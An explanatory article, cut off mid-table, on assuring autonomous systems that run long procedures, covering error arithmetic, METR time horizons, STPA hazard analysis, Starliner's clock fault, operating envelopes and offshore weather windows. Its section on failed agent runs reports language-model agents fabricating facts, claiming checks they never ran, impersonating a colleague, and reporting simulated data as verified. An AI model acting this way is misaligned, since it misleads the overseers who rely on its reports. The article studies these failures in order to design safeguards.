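# Assurance of autonomous systems that carry out long procedures under changing conditions

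## Long procedures, changing conditions and what assurance means

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without a person controlling each move. Some of these systems carry out long procedures: a flight computer may have to land an aircraft after the pilot collapses, a control system may spend hours starting up a chemical plant, and a software agent may work through the night on a company's servers. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that such a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That confidence is harder to justify for a long procedure than for a single action, because each step is another chance of error and conditions change while the procedure runs.

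### The basic terms

A gas-fired boiler illustrates most of the vocabulary. To light the boiler, the burner controller blows air through the furnace to clear out unburned gas, lights a small pilot flame, checks that the pilot is burning and only then opens the main gas valve. A procedure is an ordered set of steps like this, with branches and checks, that takes a system from a starting state (a cold furnace) to a goal (a steady flame). A run is one execution of the procedure, ending in completion, a safe stop or failure. A boiler that lights every working morning goes through about 250 runs of the same procedure a year.

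A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work and have shown that it does. For the burner, it covers the type of gas and the supply pressure. For a driverless car, it might be certain streets in dry weather, and engineers call it the operational design domain.

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a running system and checks whether stated conditions hold. The burner's monitor is a flame detector. If it detects no flame within a few seconds, the controller shuts the gas valves. This is the fallback, meaning what the system does when it cannot safely continue the procedure. The furnace is then in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain with acceptable risk. An aircraft in flight has no safe state it can reach so easily, so its fallback is usually another procedure, such as diverting to the nearest airfield, whose steps can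 also go wrong.

Autonomy is a matter of degree. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a kitchen blender in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*. A blender with three hand-selected speeds has no autonomy. It gains a little if sensors slow the blades when the food gets warm and cut the power when the blades hit something hard. At the top of their scale, a system performs all its intended tasks without human intervention. They also separate the level of autonomy from its scope, the range of things a system does by itself, and note that designers can often trade one for the other, since a machine with fewer tasks may need less supervision in them.

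The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, adds a limit on authority. Its *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) defines an autonomous system as one that achieves its goals "within delegated and bounded authority", with little or no outside control. The definition excludes software that only advises a pilot, because such software does not act. The limit on authority is the useful part for assurance because it gives an assessor something definite to check.

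Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or assessor, that a system meets stated requirements. It can differ from assurance. A lift's certificate records an inspector's decision on a certain day, but the building manager's confidence in the lift should also rest on the brake tests and maintenance log, which may later show that its condition has changed. Fisher and colleagues call certification a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. They also found that most existing standards have little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty, so a system could fully meet such a standard while the hardest questions about its behaviour remain unanswered.

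### Why long runs are different

In a long procedure, later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, opening the main gas valve is safe only if the pilot is burning. Engineers call such a requirement a precondition, which must be true before a step begins, and pair it with a postcondition, which must be true for the step to count as done. In a procedure with four steps, an error tends to show at once, but in one with several hundred it can go unnoticed. If a software agent mistakes the live database for the test copy in its first hour, it may carry out every later step correctly but on the wrong database, and each step will pass its own check.

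Conditions can also change after a procedure starts. For example, an aircraft may divert to an airfield because the weather there is clear, but fog may arrive before the aircraft does. Some conditions are invariants, which must stay true throughout a step or a whole run, and a check at the beginning becomes less reliable as time passes. Fisher and colleagues describe autonomous systems as having to balance pursuing long-term objectives against responding to change. These aims conflict because a flight computer must replan when fog reaches its destination, but would never land if it replanned at every gust. AIAA's first requirement for any autonomous function is knowledge of the system's own state and surroundings, and it wants the system to be able to assess how accurate that knowledge is.

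Some procedures also have a commit point, a step after which the procedure can no longer be undone or safely abandoned. Once a surgical robot has cut through a blood vessel, a surgeon can repair the vessel but cannot undo the cut. An aircraft that no longer has enough fuel for a second approach has also passed a commit point, even though nothing visible has happened. After a commit point, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing, so the right fallback depends on when in the procedure the trouble starts.

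### The arithmetic of length

Suppose that every step of a procedure succeeds with probability $p$, that errors at different steps are independent, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the run. A run of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n.$$

If a procedure has $n = 100$ steps and each succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.99$, the whole run succeeds with probability $p^n$, or about 0.37, so nearly two runs in three fail. For the whole run to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed with probability $0.99^{1/100}$, or about 0.9999, which is one error in 10,000 steps. Few components that work in messy real-world conditions are nearly that reliable, and requiring such reliability at every step is usually the wrong way to design the system.

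The better way is to catch errors. Let $e$ be the chance of an error at a step and $c$ the share of errors that the system detects and puts right before they do harm. Then

$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $c = 0.95$, only one step in 2,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the run of 100 steps succeeds about 95% of the time, even though errors occur as often as before. Longer runs are still less likely to succeed. At the same rates, a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about 61% of the time.

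Commit points weaken the remedy. If five of the hundred steps are irreversible, so that an error there is final, success falls from 95% to about 91%, and those five steps account for roughly half of all failed runs. This is a good reason to put the most careful checks just before irreversible steps instead of spreading them evenly.

These results assume independence, which real runs often lack. Dependence between errors does not necessarily lower the overall success rate. If all the errors fell together in one run out of a hundred, every step would still have a 1% error rate, but 99% of runs would succeed. Dependence between an error and its check is more serious because it lowers the catch rate, $c$. A catch rate of 95% assumes that whatever causes an error does not also affect the check. If a false altitude reading affects both the descent and the check on it, the catch rate for that error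 is close to zero. The 95% result is therefore best read as what recovery can achieve when the checks have their own sources of information.

### Four kinds of system

What $e$ and $c$ are, and whether anyone can know them, depends on how the system chooses its next step.

Scripted automation, such as the burner controller, follows branches that engineers wrote in advance. It does the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs, so a tester can check the branches one at a time. The doubt is about mistakes in the branches and situations for which nobody wrote one.

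A planner receives a goal and a model of the available actions, with the preconditions and effects of each, and searches for a sequence that leads to the goal. A warehouse robot that works out its own order of pick-ups is an example. Engineers can often prove that a plan is correct relative to the model, but this doesn't show that the model matches the warehouse, and the plan may be one that no person has ever reviewed. When something goes wrong, engineers can inspect the model to help find the cause. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit, either because it has the wrong value for the limit or because it has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The two cases look the same from the roadside but need different repairs.

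Learned robot controllers turn camera images and joint positions directly into motor commands, using patterns extracted in training from demonstrations or trial and error. They can handle cloth, cables and other things that scripted controllers can't. But they have no written rules to inspect, and good average performance in training is little evidence of how they will respond to an input unlike anything in the training data. Over a long run, the controller can produce such inputs itself, when a small slip puts the arm in an unfamiliar position and makes the next command worse.

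A language-model agent is a language model that chooses actions, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and reacts to the results over many steps. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on how to validate these agents and related systems, and identifies five ways in which agents depart from the assumptions of classical testing. First, the same starting state can lead to different paths, because the model's choices are partly random and the available tools change. Second, failures often arise from interactions between the planner, memory and tools, which tests of single components miss. Third, goals such as "escalate appropriately" are hard to state exactly. Fourth, agents work among live services and other people, which a fixed test set-up cannot reproduce. Fifth, behaviour can drift over a long stretch of work as memory builds up and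 the software changes. This last departure matters most for long procedures, but it has had the least study by number of papers. Of the 262, 14 deal mainly with validity over time, compared with 105 on behavioural evaluation.

Real systems combine the four approaches. AIAA describes aerospace systems in which logical rules switch between modes while differential equations govern the inner control loop. It also warns that machine learning is not the only path to autonomy, so designers should weigh its benefits against the difficulty of verifying it. An emergency-landing system might use a script for the sequence, a planner to choose the runway and a learned component to find the runway in a camera image. Because the script's preconditions rely on the image recognition, the script can be no more dependable than that recognition.

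### How long a task can AI agents finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, directly measures how language-model agents' success falls as tasks get longer. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the human needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

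*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results for November 2026. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. A news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), gives a looser, larger figure of about a working week and notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Both figures are far above the 110 minutes or so that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the metric, reported for the best models of its day. That paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and attributed the gains chiefly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, or a lower $e$ and a higher $c$ in the terms used above.

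The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

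Even with these corrections, the horizon does not measure safety. By definition, an agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and it would be dependable only on far shorter ones. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of human work, an agent that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR's fitted curve has a different shape, so this figure gives only a sense of scale. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

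The 50% is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, a model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An operator gains nothing by retrying a task that the agent always fails, and cannot tell from the horizon which third a new task belongs to.

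Agents perform worse outside the test set. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its own studies found that agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside the two companies. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures. The exact ratios deserve little weight because an extrapolation and a company's internal records are different kinds of measurement, but a gap of that size is hard to explain by method alone. Models also show weak judgment. Faisal reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, its staff found none of them good enough to use, although the best recent model came close.

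The main difficulty is that the score counts only completed tasks. A burner that locks out one morning in ten has a success rate of 90% and may be perfectly safe, since each failure ends with the gas valves shut. In a test scored only on completion, an agent that stops halfway and asks for help gets zero, as does one that deletes the customer records. An agent that finishes the job but leaves a security hole can get full marks unless the test checks for one. The horizon measures how hard a task an agent can complete, which bears on whether the agent is worth using. Judging safety also requires knowing how the failed runs ended and what the agent did during the successful ones.

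## Finding out how a long run can go wrong

A completion score counts failures after they have happened. Engineers look for possible harm beforehand with a hazard analysis, a systematic search of a design for ways it could lead to injury, damage or another serious loss. Older methods concentrate on parts that break, but long procedures often go wrong while every part is working, because a step happens at the wrong time or relies on information that is no longer true.

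### Hazards without a broken part

Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into components, estimates how likely each one is to fail and combines the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that this works only if the components operate independently and behave the same in the system as they do alone. They accept that these assumptions hold well enough for older electromechanical equipment. The assumptions hold less well for software, which does not wear out or fail at random. Software does what its code specifies, even in situations its writers did not foresee.

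One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. Its software had to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown, but unfolding the legs also set off those sensors. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the landing software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. No component had failed, but the software had treated a signal produced in an earlier step as proof of landing in a later one.

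STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) looks for such cases by treating safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a program or a person, sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback comes back. Next they list the commands that would be unsafe, and finally they work out how each one could occur.

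A command can be unsafe in four ways. The burner's purge, the blast of air before lighting, can go wrong in all of them.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example at the purge step | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | After a failed ignition, the controller lights the pilot again without purging | Gas from the failed attempt explodes |
| Done when it should not be | The controller starts the purge while a low flame is burning | The air blows out the flame and gas flows unlit |
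| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller purges, then waits an hour before lighting the pilot while a valve leaks | Gas collects again before ignition |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The controller stops the fan after five seconds | Some of the gas stays in the furnace |

Purging for too long wastes heat but is not dangerous, so that half of the last row needs no entry.

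Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe, so each entry must state the conditions that make the command unsafe. A full entry includes the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. In their worked example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller applies the brakes during a normal take-off. The hazard is that the aircraft slows down after passing a commit point, the highest speed at which the crew can still safely abandon the take-off.

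The context must describe the real situation, even if the controller has recorded something different. "The controller brakes when it has wrongly registered a landing" is a poor entry because it assumes a cause, and an analyst who starts there may overlook other causes. Analysts also keep an entry when a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and in the worst case the safeguard fails too. For example, they keep the entry for automatic brakes that do nothing on landing, even though pilots can brake by hand.

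*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts causal scenarios into four classes according to where the control loop goes wrong. The controller could cause a missed purge if its program skips the step after a restart. The feedback could cause one if a stuck airflow switch reports airflow when there is none. The command could also fail to reach the fan, or the fan could run as commanded while a blocked flue stops the air. Each cause needs a different remedy, and correcting the program would fix only the first.

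Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe command as provably complete, but that claim doesn't cover the contexts, which analysts still have to think of. For a procedure of 100 steps, they face 400 questions before considering any contexts. Leveson and Thomas also report that STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, in all comparisons so far. This finding deserves some caution because it comes from the method's own developers, and a longer list may still omit the scenario that will matter.

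### Starliner's wrong clock

A controller chooses its commands using a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. A burner controller's model may be little more than a stored note that the purge is complete. Thomas (2013) observes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often occur when the process model is wrong. Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, came close to such an accident on its first orbital flight.

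The Starliner capsule flew without a crew on 20 December 2019. According to NASA's *Update on Boeing's Orbital Flight Test*, Boeing had proposed the flight to validate that the system could protect astronauts. After separating from its Atlas V rocket, Starliner had to perform several manoeuvres at times set by its own mission clock. One was the orbital insertion burn, an engine firing to put it into the right orbit.

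Starliner set its clock from the rocket's. NASA explained in March 2020 that the rocket sets the correct time during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, but a coding error made Starliner read the time before the terminal count had begun. This left Starliner's clock about 11 hours off, so after separation the capsule followed the timetable for a different part of the mission and missed the burn.

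The wrong time also set off unnecessary thruster firings. NASASpaceflight (2026), a news site, reports that these used a lot of propellant and that ten thrusters failed. Ground controllers tried to intervene, but radio interference intermittently blocked their commands. NASA called off the docking with the space station.

In STPA's terms, one wrong value produced both a missing command and several unwanted ones. A check that compared each command with the timetable would have missed both problems if it used the same clock. The error was easy to see from outside, because a spacecraft that has just separated from its rocket cannot be 11 hours into its flight.

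The missed burn prompted Boeing and NASA to review the software for the rest of the mission while Starliner was in orbit. They found a second fault, which affected how the capsule would discard its service module, a section with its own thrusters, before re-entry. The software had translated the disposal sequence incorrectly for the module's propulsion controller. SpaceNews reported that the module could have bumped into the capsule and damaged it. Spaceflight Now's *Safety panel concerned about quality control on Boeing crew capsule* reports that mission control sent up a correction shortly before re-entry. Starliner landed safely in New Mexico on 22 December. If the clock had been right, the team might have had no reason to look for the second fault.

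NASA published its first findings in *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020), a blog post that also announced the arrival of SpaceX's capsule at its launch site. NASA concluded that intervention from the ground had prevented the loss of the vehicle in both cases. Design and coding mistakes had introduced the two defects, and testing had missed them although they were detectable. SpaceNews quoted Doug Loverro, then NASA's head of human spaceflight, as saying, "We could have lost a spacecraft twice during this mission."

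Boeing had tested the flight in separate pieces. John Mulholland, a Boeing vice president, told reporters that one test ended when the capsule separates from the rocket, according to UPI (2020). The test therefore stopped just before the wrong clock would have done any damage. He said the engineers had thought it logical to avoid a continuous run of about 25 hours, and that cost was not the reason.

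This is Boeing's account, but NASA's review is consistent with it. *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (NASASpaceflight, 2020) reports that the final 80 recommendations included an end-to-end test before every flight, which Boeing had not run before this one. Running the whole mission is not enough by itself, because even a 25-hour test would have passed if the simulated rocket had supplied the correct time from the start. In its March update, NASA accordingly asked for simulations close enough to the real flight system to expose such faults.

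Both defects lay where one part of the system passed information to another. Kathy Lueders, who succeeded Loverro, told reporters, "Where we had problems was across interfaces." Steve Stich, manager of NASA's commercial crew programme, added that NASA had looked less closely at Boeing's software than it should have, partly because SpaceX's less traditional methods had drawn its attention. It is harder to judge how well the reviews dealt with the underlying causes, because NASA did not publish the individual recommendations. Aerospace America has since reported criticism that investigations of Starliner's problems did not reach the root causes or do enough about them.

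### Ninety-five failed agent runs

For a language-model agent, the process model is mostly text: the plan, notes and tool results that the model reads before choosing its next action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this text can become wrong. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Labelling this run "Task not completed" would be accurate but would do little to help anyone prevent similar failures.

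Wang and colleagues record each failure as an episode, noting where the error began, how it spread, whether anything detected it, what response followed and what the consequence was. They used this method on 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions that often require web research, and seven came from a second collection.

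In the Who&When runs, the median error began 18% of the way through, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the original errors were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a fact without a source or a claimed check that the agent had never performed.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those 68 (88%) no agent acted on it. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify results, noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

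Detecting a problem did not fix it either. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34. No response fully removed the faulty state, though four removed part of it. Typically an agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the false assumption, so it repeated the same loop with slight variations.

Part of this result follows from how Wang and colleagues chose their runs. They looked only at failures, and in each one they traced the earliest error whose effects lasted to the end. If an agent had fully corrected that error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The study therefore shows how detection and repair fail, but it cannot be used to estimate how often agents catch their mistakes, which is the $c$ in the earlier formula.

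Restoring the agent's own state to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have covered 74% of the episodes, and a fixed statement of the task and its limits could have covered 67%. These figures are judgments based on the information each control would have had, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

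Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one. Wang and colleagues had no measure of agreement between human annotators, but they compared Claude's results with the human labels in Who&When, which mark the decisive mistake in each run. Claude placed the origin within one step of that mistake in 59% of runs. It placed it earlier than the label in 37 of the 88 runs and later in 11. An earlier origin may still be consistent with the label, because a false assumption can enter the plan well before the mistake that makes it decisive.

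The choice of tasks is a more serious limit for safety. Every task involved answering questions or programming in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and no run in the sample changed a shared or outside system. The study therefore provides no evidence about errors that pass a commit point, such as a payment to the wrong person. Both collections also date from 2025, and newer agents may fail less often or in other ways.

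Magentic-One is a system with a coordinating agent and several specialists. A text search of its 58 Who&When runs, which did not depend on Claude's annotation, found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 failures. An STPA diagram of such a system should include the surrounding software as a controller, since it can issue the final answer by itself.

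### How earlier mistakes cause later ones

The simple formula for a long run assumes that every step has the same chance of error. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with a task so easy that only its length should matter. They gave a language model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It needed no outside knowledge and did not have to make a plan.

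All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain.

The growing length of the input was one possible cause, since models often do worse with more text to read. To separate this from the effect of the mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still almost perfect after an error-free history. Accuracy fell when histories of the same length contained more errors.

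Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more errors when its earlier errors are in the text it is continuing. A plausible explanation is that models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong answers another wrong answer becomes more likely. Larger models did better with long histories but remained prone to self-conditioning.

When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the effect disappeared, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. Among models that reasoned first, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

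Other remedies worked less well. Instructions to recheck earlier answers helped some models at first, but the checking used up the space available for text and introduced new mistakes. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped more. That suits a running total, where the model needs only the latest value, but it would be dangerous in a procedure where step 50 depends on a setting from step 3.

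GPT-5, the strongest model in these experiments, dates from August 2025. Leading models now routinely reason before they answer, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was for the models that answered directly. The time horizons METR measures have also lengthened considerably since August 2025. This is good evidence that models perform better on long tasks, but it does not isolate the effect of self-conditioning, because the tasks also require knowledge and planning.

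On the adding task, Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Reasoning stopped old mistakes from causing new ones, but did not remove the old ones. A single old mistake may ruin an agent's run, for example if the agent treats the live database as the test copy.

The models' written reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why those answers did no harm. An agent in the middle of a procedure cannot ignore its history, because the history records what it has already done. In more realistic tests, Sinha and colleagues judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failed runs on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on an online-shopping test and 48% on simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates from written descriptions of the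 failures. An agent may repeat a mistake because it is copying itself, or because it is still reading the same misleading web page.

### The hazard list

A hazard analysis helps the people who build and run a system only if they can act on its results. For each step, it should list what could go wrong, what evidence would reveal it and who or what must respond. A few entries for the systems described so far might look like this.

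| Step | Hazard | Evidence that would reveal it | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purge the furnace | Gas remains when the pilot lights | Measured airflow for the full purge time | The burner controller blocks ignition and purges again |
| Set the mission clock | Later manoeuvres happen at the wrong time | A comparison with the rocket's clock after lift-off | The flight software corrects the clock before the first manoeuvre |
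| Discard the service module | The module hits the capsule | A test of the sequence with the real propulsion controller | Engineers correct the software before launch |
| Ask a colleague a question | The message goes to the wrong person | The recipient's name in the chat log | A separate checker makes the agent correct its notes and send the message again |
| Delete old records | The agent is connected to the live database | The server's own identifier, read just before deletion | The database tool blocks the command and alerts an operator |

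The evidence should come from a source that the error cannot have corrupted, such as the server's own identifier rather than the agent's notes. It must also arrive early enough for someone to act before the next commit point.

The last column must name a specific responder and give a response that corrects both the faulty information and the next action. In 14 of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", and nobody followed it up. The responder must also be able to reach the system. Starliner's ground controllers knew something was wrong, but radio interference hampered them when the capsule needed new commands.

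Sometimes no available sensor or record would reveal a hazard in time, so the evidence column stays empty and no runtime monitor can catch the hazard. The designers then have to change the step or keep the system out of the conditions in which the hazard can arise.

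## Setting the conditions under which the system may run

Designers write down the conditions under which a system may run, called its operating envelope, to keep it out of hazardous ones. An envelope works only if someone can tell at any moment whether the system is inside it. A limit of "less than 2.5 mm of rain an hour" meets this requirement if someone has a rain gauge, but "good weather" does not, because two operators can disagree about whether drizzle counts.

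### Boundaries that someone can measure

*Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503, sets out how to write an envelope for an automated vehicle. It sorts conditions into three classes. Scenery elements are fixed things such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are moving things, including other traffic and the vehicle itself. The standard divides each class into finer attributes, and the writer must give an objective measurement for each attribute.

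A general term in the envelope covers every case that falls under it. A manufacturer that lists "rainfall" has accepted rain of every intensity, so if its car can handle only light rain, the envelope must state a limit of 2.5 mm an hour. Likewise, a manufacturer that lists a harbour district has accepted any level crossing in it, unless the envelope excludes the crossing.

Limits can depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Limits can also restrict how long a condition lasts, such as heavy rain for no more than two minutes.

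ISO distinguishes the envelope from the conditions the vehicle will meet where it works. For example, a shuttle's envelope may exclude fog even though its route is foggy on 20 mornings a year. The operator needs to know this before deployment, because on each of those mornings the shuttle will have to stay in the depot or use its fallback.

An ISO envelope excludes the role of a human driver or dispatcher and covers the vehicle's internal condition only in an annex. A long procedure often depends on both, so its envelope should include them. The table applies the idea to a shuttle and to a software agent that moves customer records overnight. The rain and speed limits come from ISO's examples, and the other figures are illustrative.

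| Kind of condition | Driverless shuttle | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Rain below 2.5 mm an hour | The database version used in testing |
| Location | One mapped route, without its level crossing | Two named servers |
| Equipment health | Every camera sends at least 20 images a second | A backup less than 24 hours old |
| Communications | Control room reachable within half a second | Servers reply within two seconds |
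| People present | No standing passengers | No staff editing the records, and an operator on call |
| The system's own limits | 70 km/h in dry weather, 40 km/h in rain | At most 500 records in a batch |

Aviation has adopted the idea with few changes. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a definition similar to the automotive one and extends it to any AI-based system. The paper stresses that an envelope needs the relationships between parameters as well as the range of each. An aircraft's landing speed, for instance, depends on the weather and visibility. Offshore engineers usually write their envelopes as combinations of wave height and wave period. They have also had to deal with how long the conditions will last, which ISO's examples barely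 address.

### Conditions that have to last

A long run is justified only if there is good reason to expect that conditions will stay inside the envelope until the next point where the system can stop safely.

An operator can't tell from average conditions whether acceptable weather will last long enough to complete a procedure. *Weather Windows and Operational Limits*, a guide from the offshore lifting equipment maker Norwegian Dynamics, compares two sequences of 12 equal time intervals, each with acceptable weather in eight. If a job needs four acceptable intervals in a row, the first sequence offers no chance to do it, while the second offers two because its acceptable intervals are grouped together.

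DNV, a company that sets technical standards for ships and offshore structures, has turned this requirement into a planning method. Its standard DNV-ST-N001, whose current edition is DNV (2023), covers marine operations such as sea transport and offshore installation. Wang (2026), in *DNV-ST-N001*, summarises the method for a weather-restricted operation, meaning one short enough to plan against a forecast. The planner adds a contingency for delays, $T_C$, to the planned operation period, $T_{POP}$, to get the reference period that the forecast must cover:

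$$T_R = T_{POP} + T_C.$$

The planner then multiplies the operational limit by a factor, $\alpha$, which is below 1 and allows for forecast error:

$$OP_{WF} = \alpha \times OP_{LIM}.$$

The forecast must stay below $OP_{WF}$ for the whole of $T_R$.

Suppose a crane vessel must place a module on the seabed. The work takes 16 hours, cannot stop halfway and will begin four hours after the forecast is issued. *Alpha Factors Explained*, a help page for planning software that cites the standard's clauses, counts $T_{POP}$ for such work from when the forecast is issued, so here it is 20 hours. With 10 hours of contingency, the forecast must cover 30 hours. If the limit is a significant wave height of 2.0 m (roughly the average of the highest third of the waves) and the factor is 0.75, the forecast height may not exceed 1.5 m during those 30 hours. A forecast of 1.6 m in hour 27 would rule out the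 lift, even though the crew plans to finish in hour 20 and could work safely in 1.6 m waves.

The method matches these accounts of the standard, but 0.75 is not a fixed value. The factor depends on the wave height, how far ahead the forecast extends, the quality of the forecast and whether anyone measures the waves on site. For a 2.0 m limit, the table in *Alpha Factors Explained* gives 0.95 up to 12 hours ahead and 0.92 up to 24 hours. *How Can I Decrease My Alpha Factor Margin?*, from the forecast vendor DTN, uses 0.84 for a job of under 12 hours without monitoring, which gives 1.68 m. With a factor of 0.92, the example's limit would be 1.84 m and the lift could go ahead. A planner should therefore take the factor for each operation from the current standard, not reuse one from another job.

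Stricter limits on operating conditions leave fewer opportunities to run the system. Norwegian Dynamics searched six weeks of readings from a buoy in the western Atlantic for calm periods of at least 24 hours. It found ten with waves below 2.5 m but only two with waves below 1.5 m.

If the crew can interrupt the work, *Alpha Factors Explained* instead gives $T_{POP}$ as the time between two forecasts plus the time needed to stop safely. If forecasts arrive every 12 hours and the crew needs five hours to make the work safe, $T_{POP}$ is 17 hours, even for a job that takes a week. In the worst case, the crew learns of bad weather only from the next forecast and then has just enough good weather left to stop. The stopping time needs its own estimate, a subject DNV GL covers in *Safe termination of DP operations using battery hybrid DP systems*, a report for Norway's petroleum safety regulator.

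If $T_{POP}$ exceeds 72 hours, the operation no longer counts as weather-restricted, and engineers must design it for the extreme weather of the season. Designers of other long procedures can likewise either add enough safe stopping points that a forecast covers each stretch between them, or build the system to withstand whatever might happen during the procedure.

### When one factor is not enough

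Multiplying the limit by a single factor works best when the chance of success falls slowly as conditions worsen. *Operational Criteria for DP-operated Vessels* (Gutsch, Ludvigsen and Solaas, 2026) tested this in simulations for Norway's offshore safety regulator. One case was a gangway between a floating hotel and an oil production ship. Computer-controlled thrusters hold the hotel in position, and people have to stop using the gangway if it extends or tilts too far.

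The table shows how often the operation stayed within its limits with a wave period of 10 seconds, a wind of 10 m/s and a current of 0.2 m/s.

| Significant wave height | Waves 30° off the bow (150° heading) | Waves from straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 99% | 100% |
| 3.0 m | 65% | 100% |
| 3.5 m | 14% | 100% |
| 4.0 m | 1% | 100% |
| 4.5 m | 0% | 96% |
| 5.0 m | 0% | 64% |

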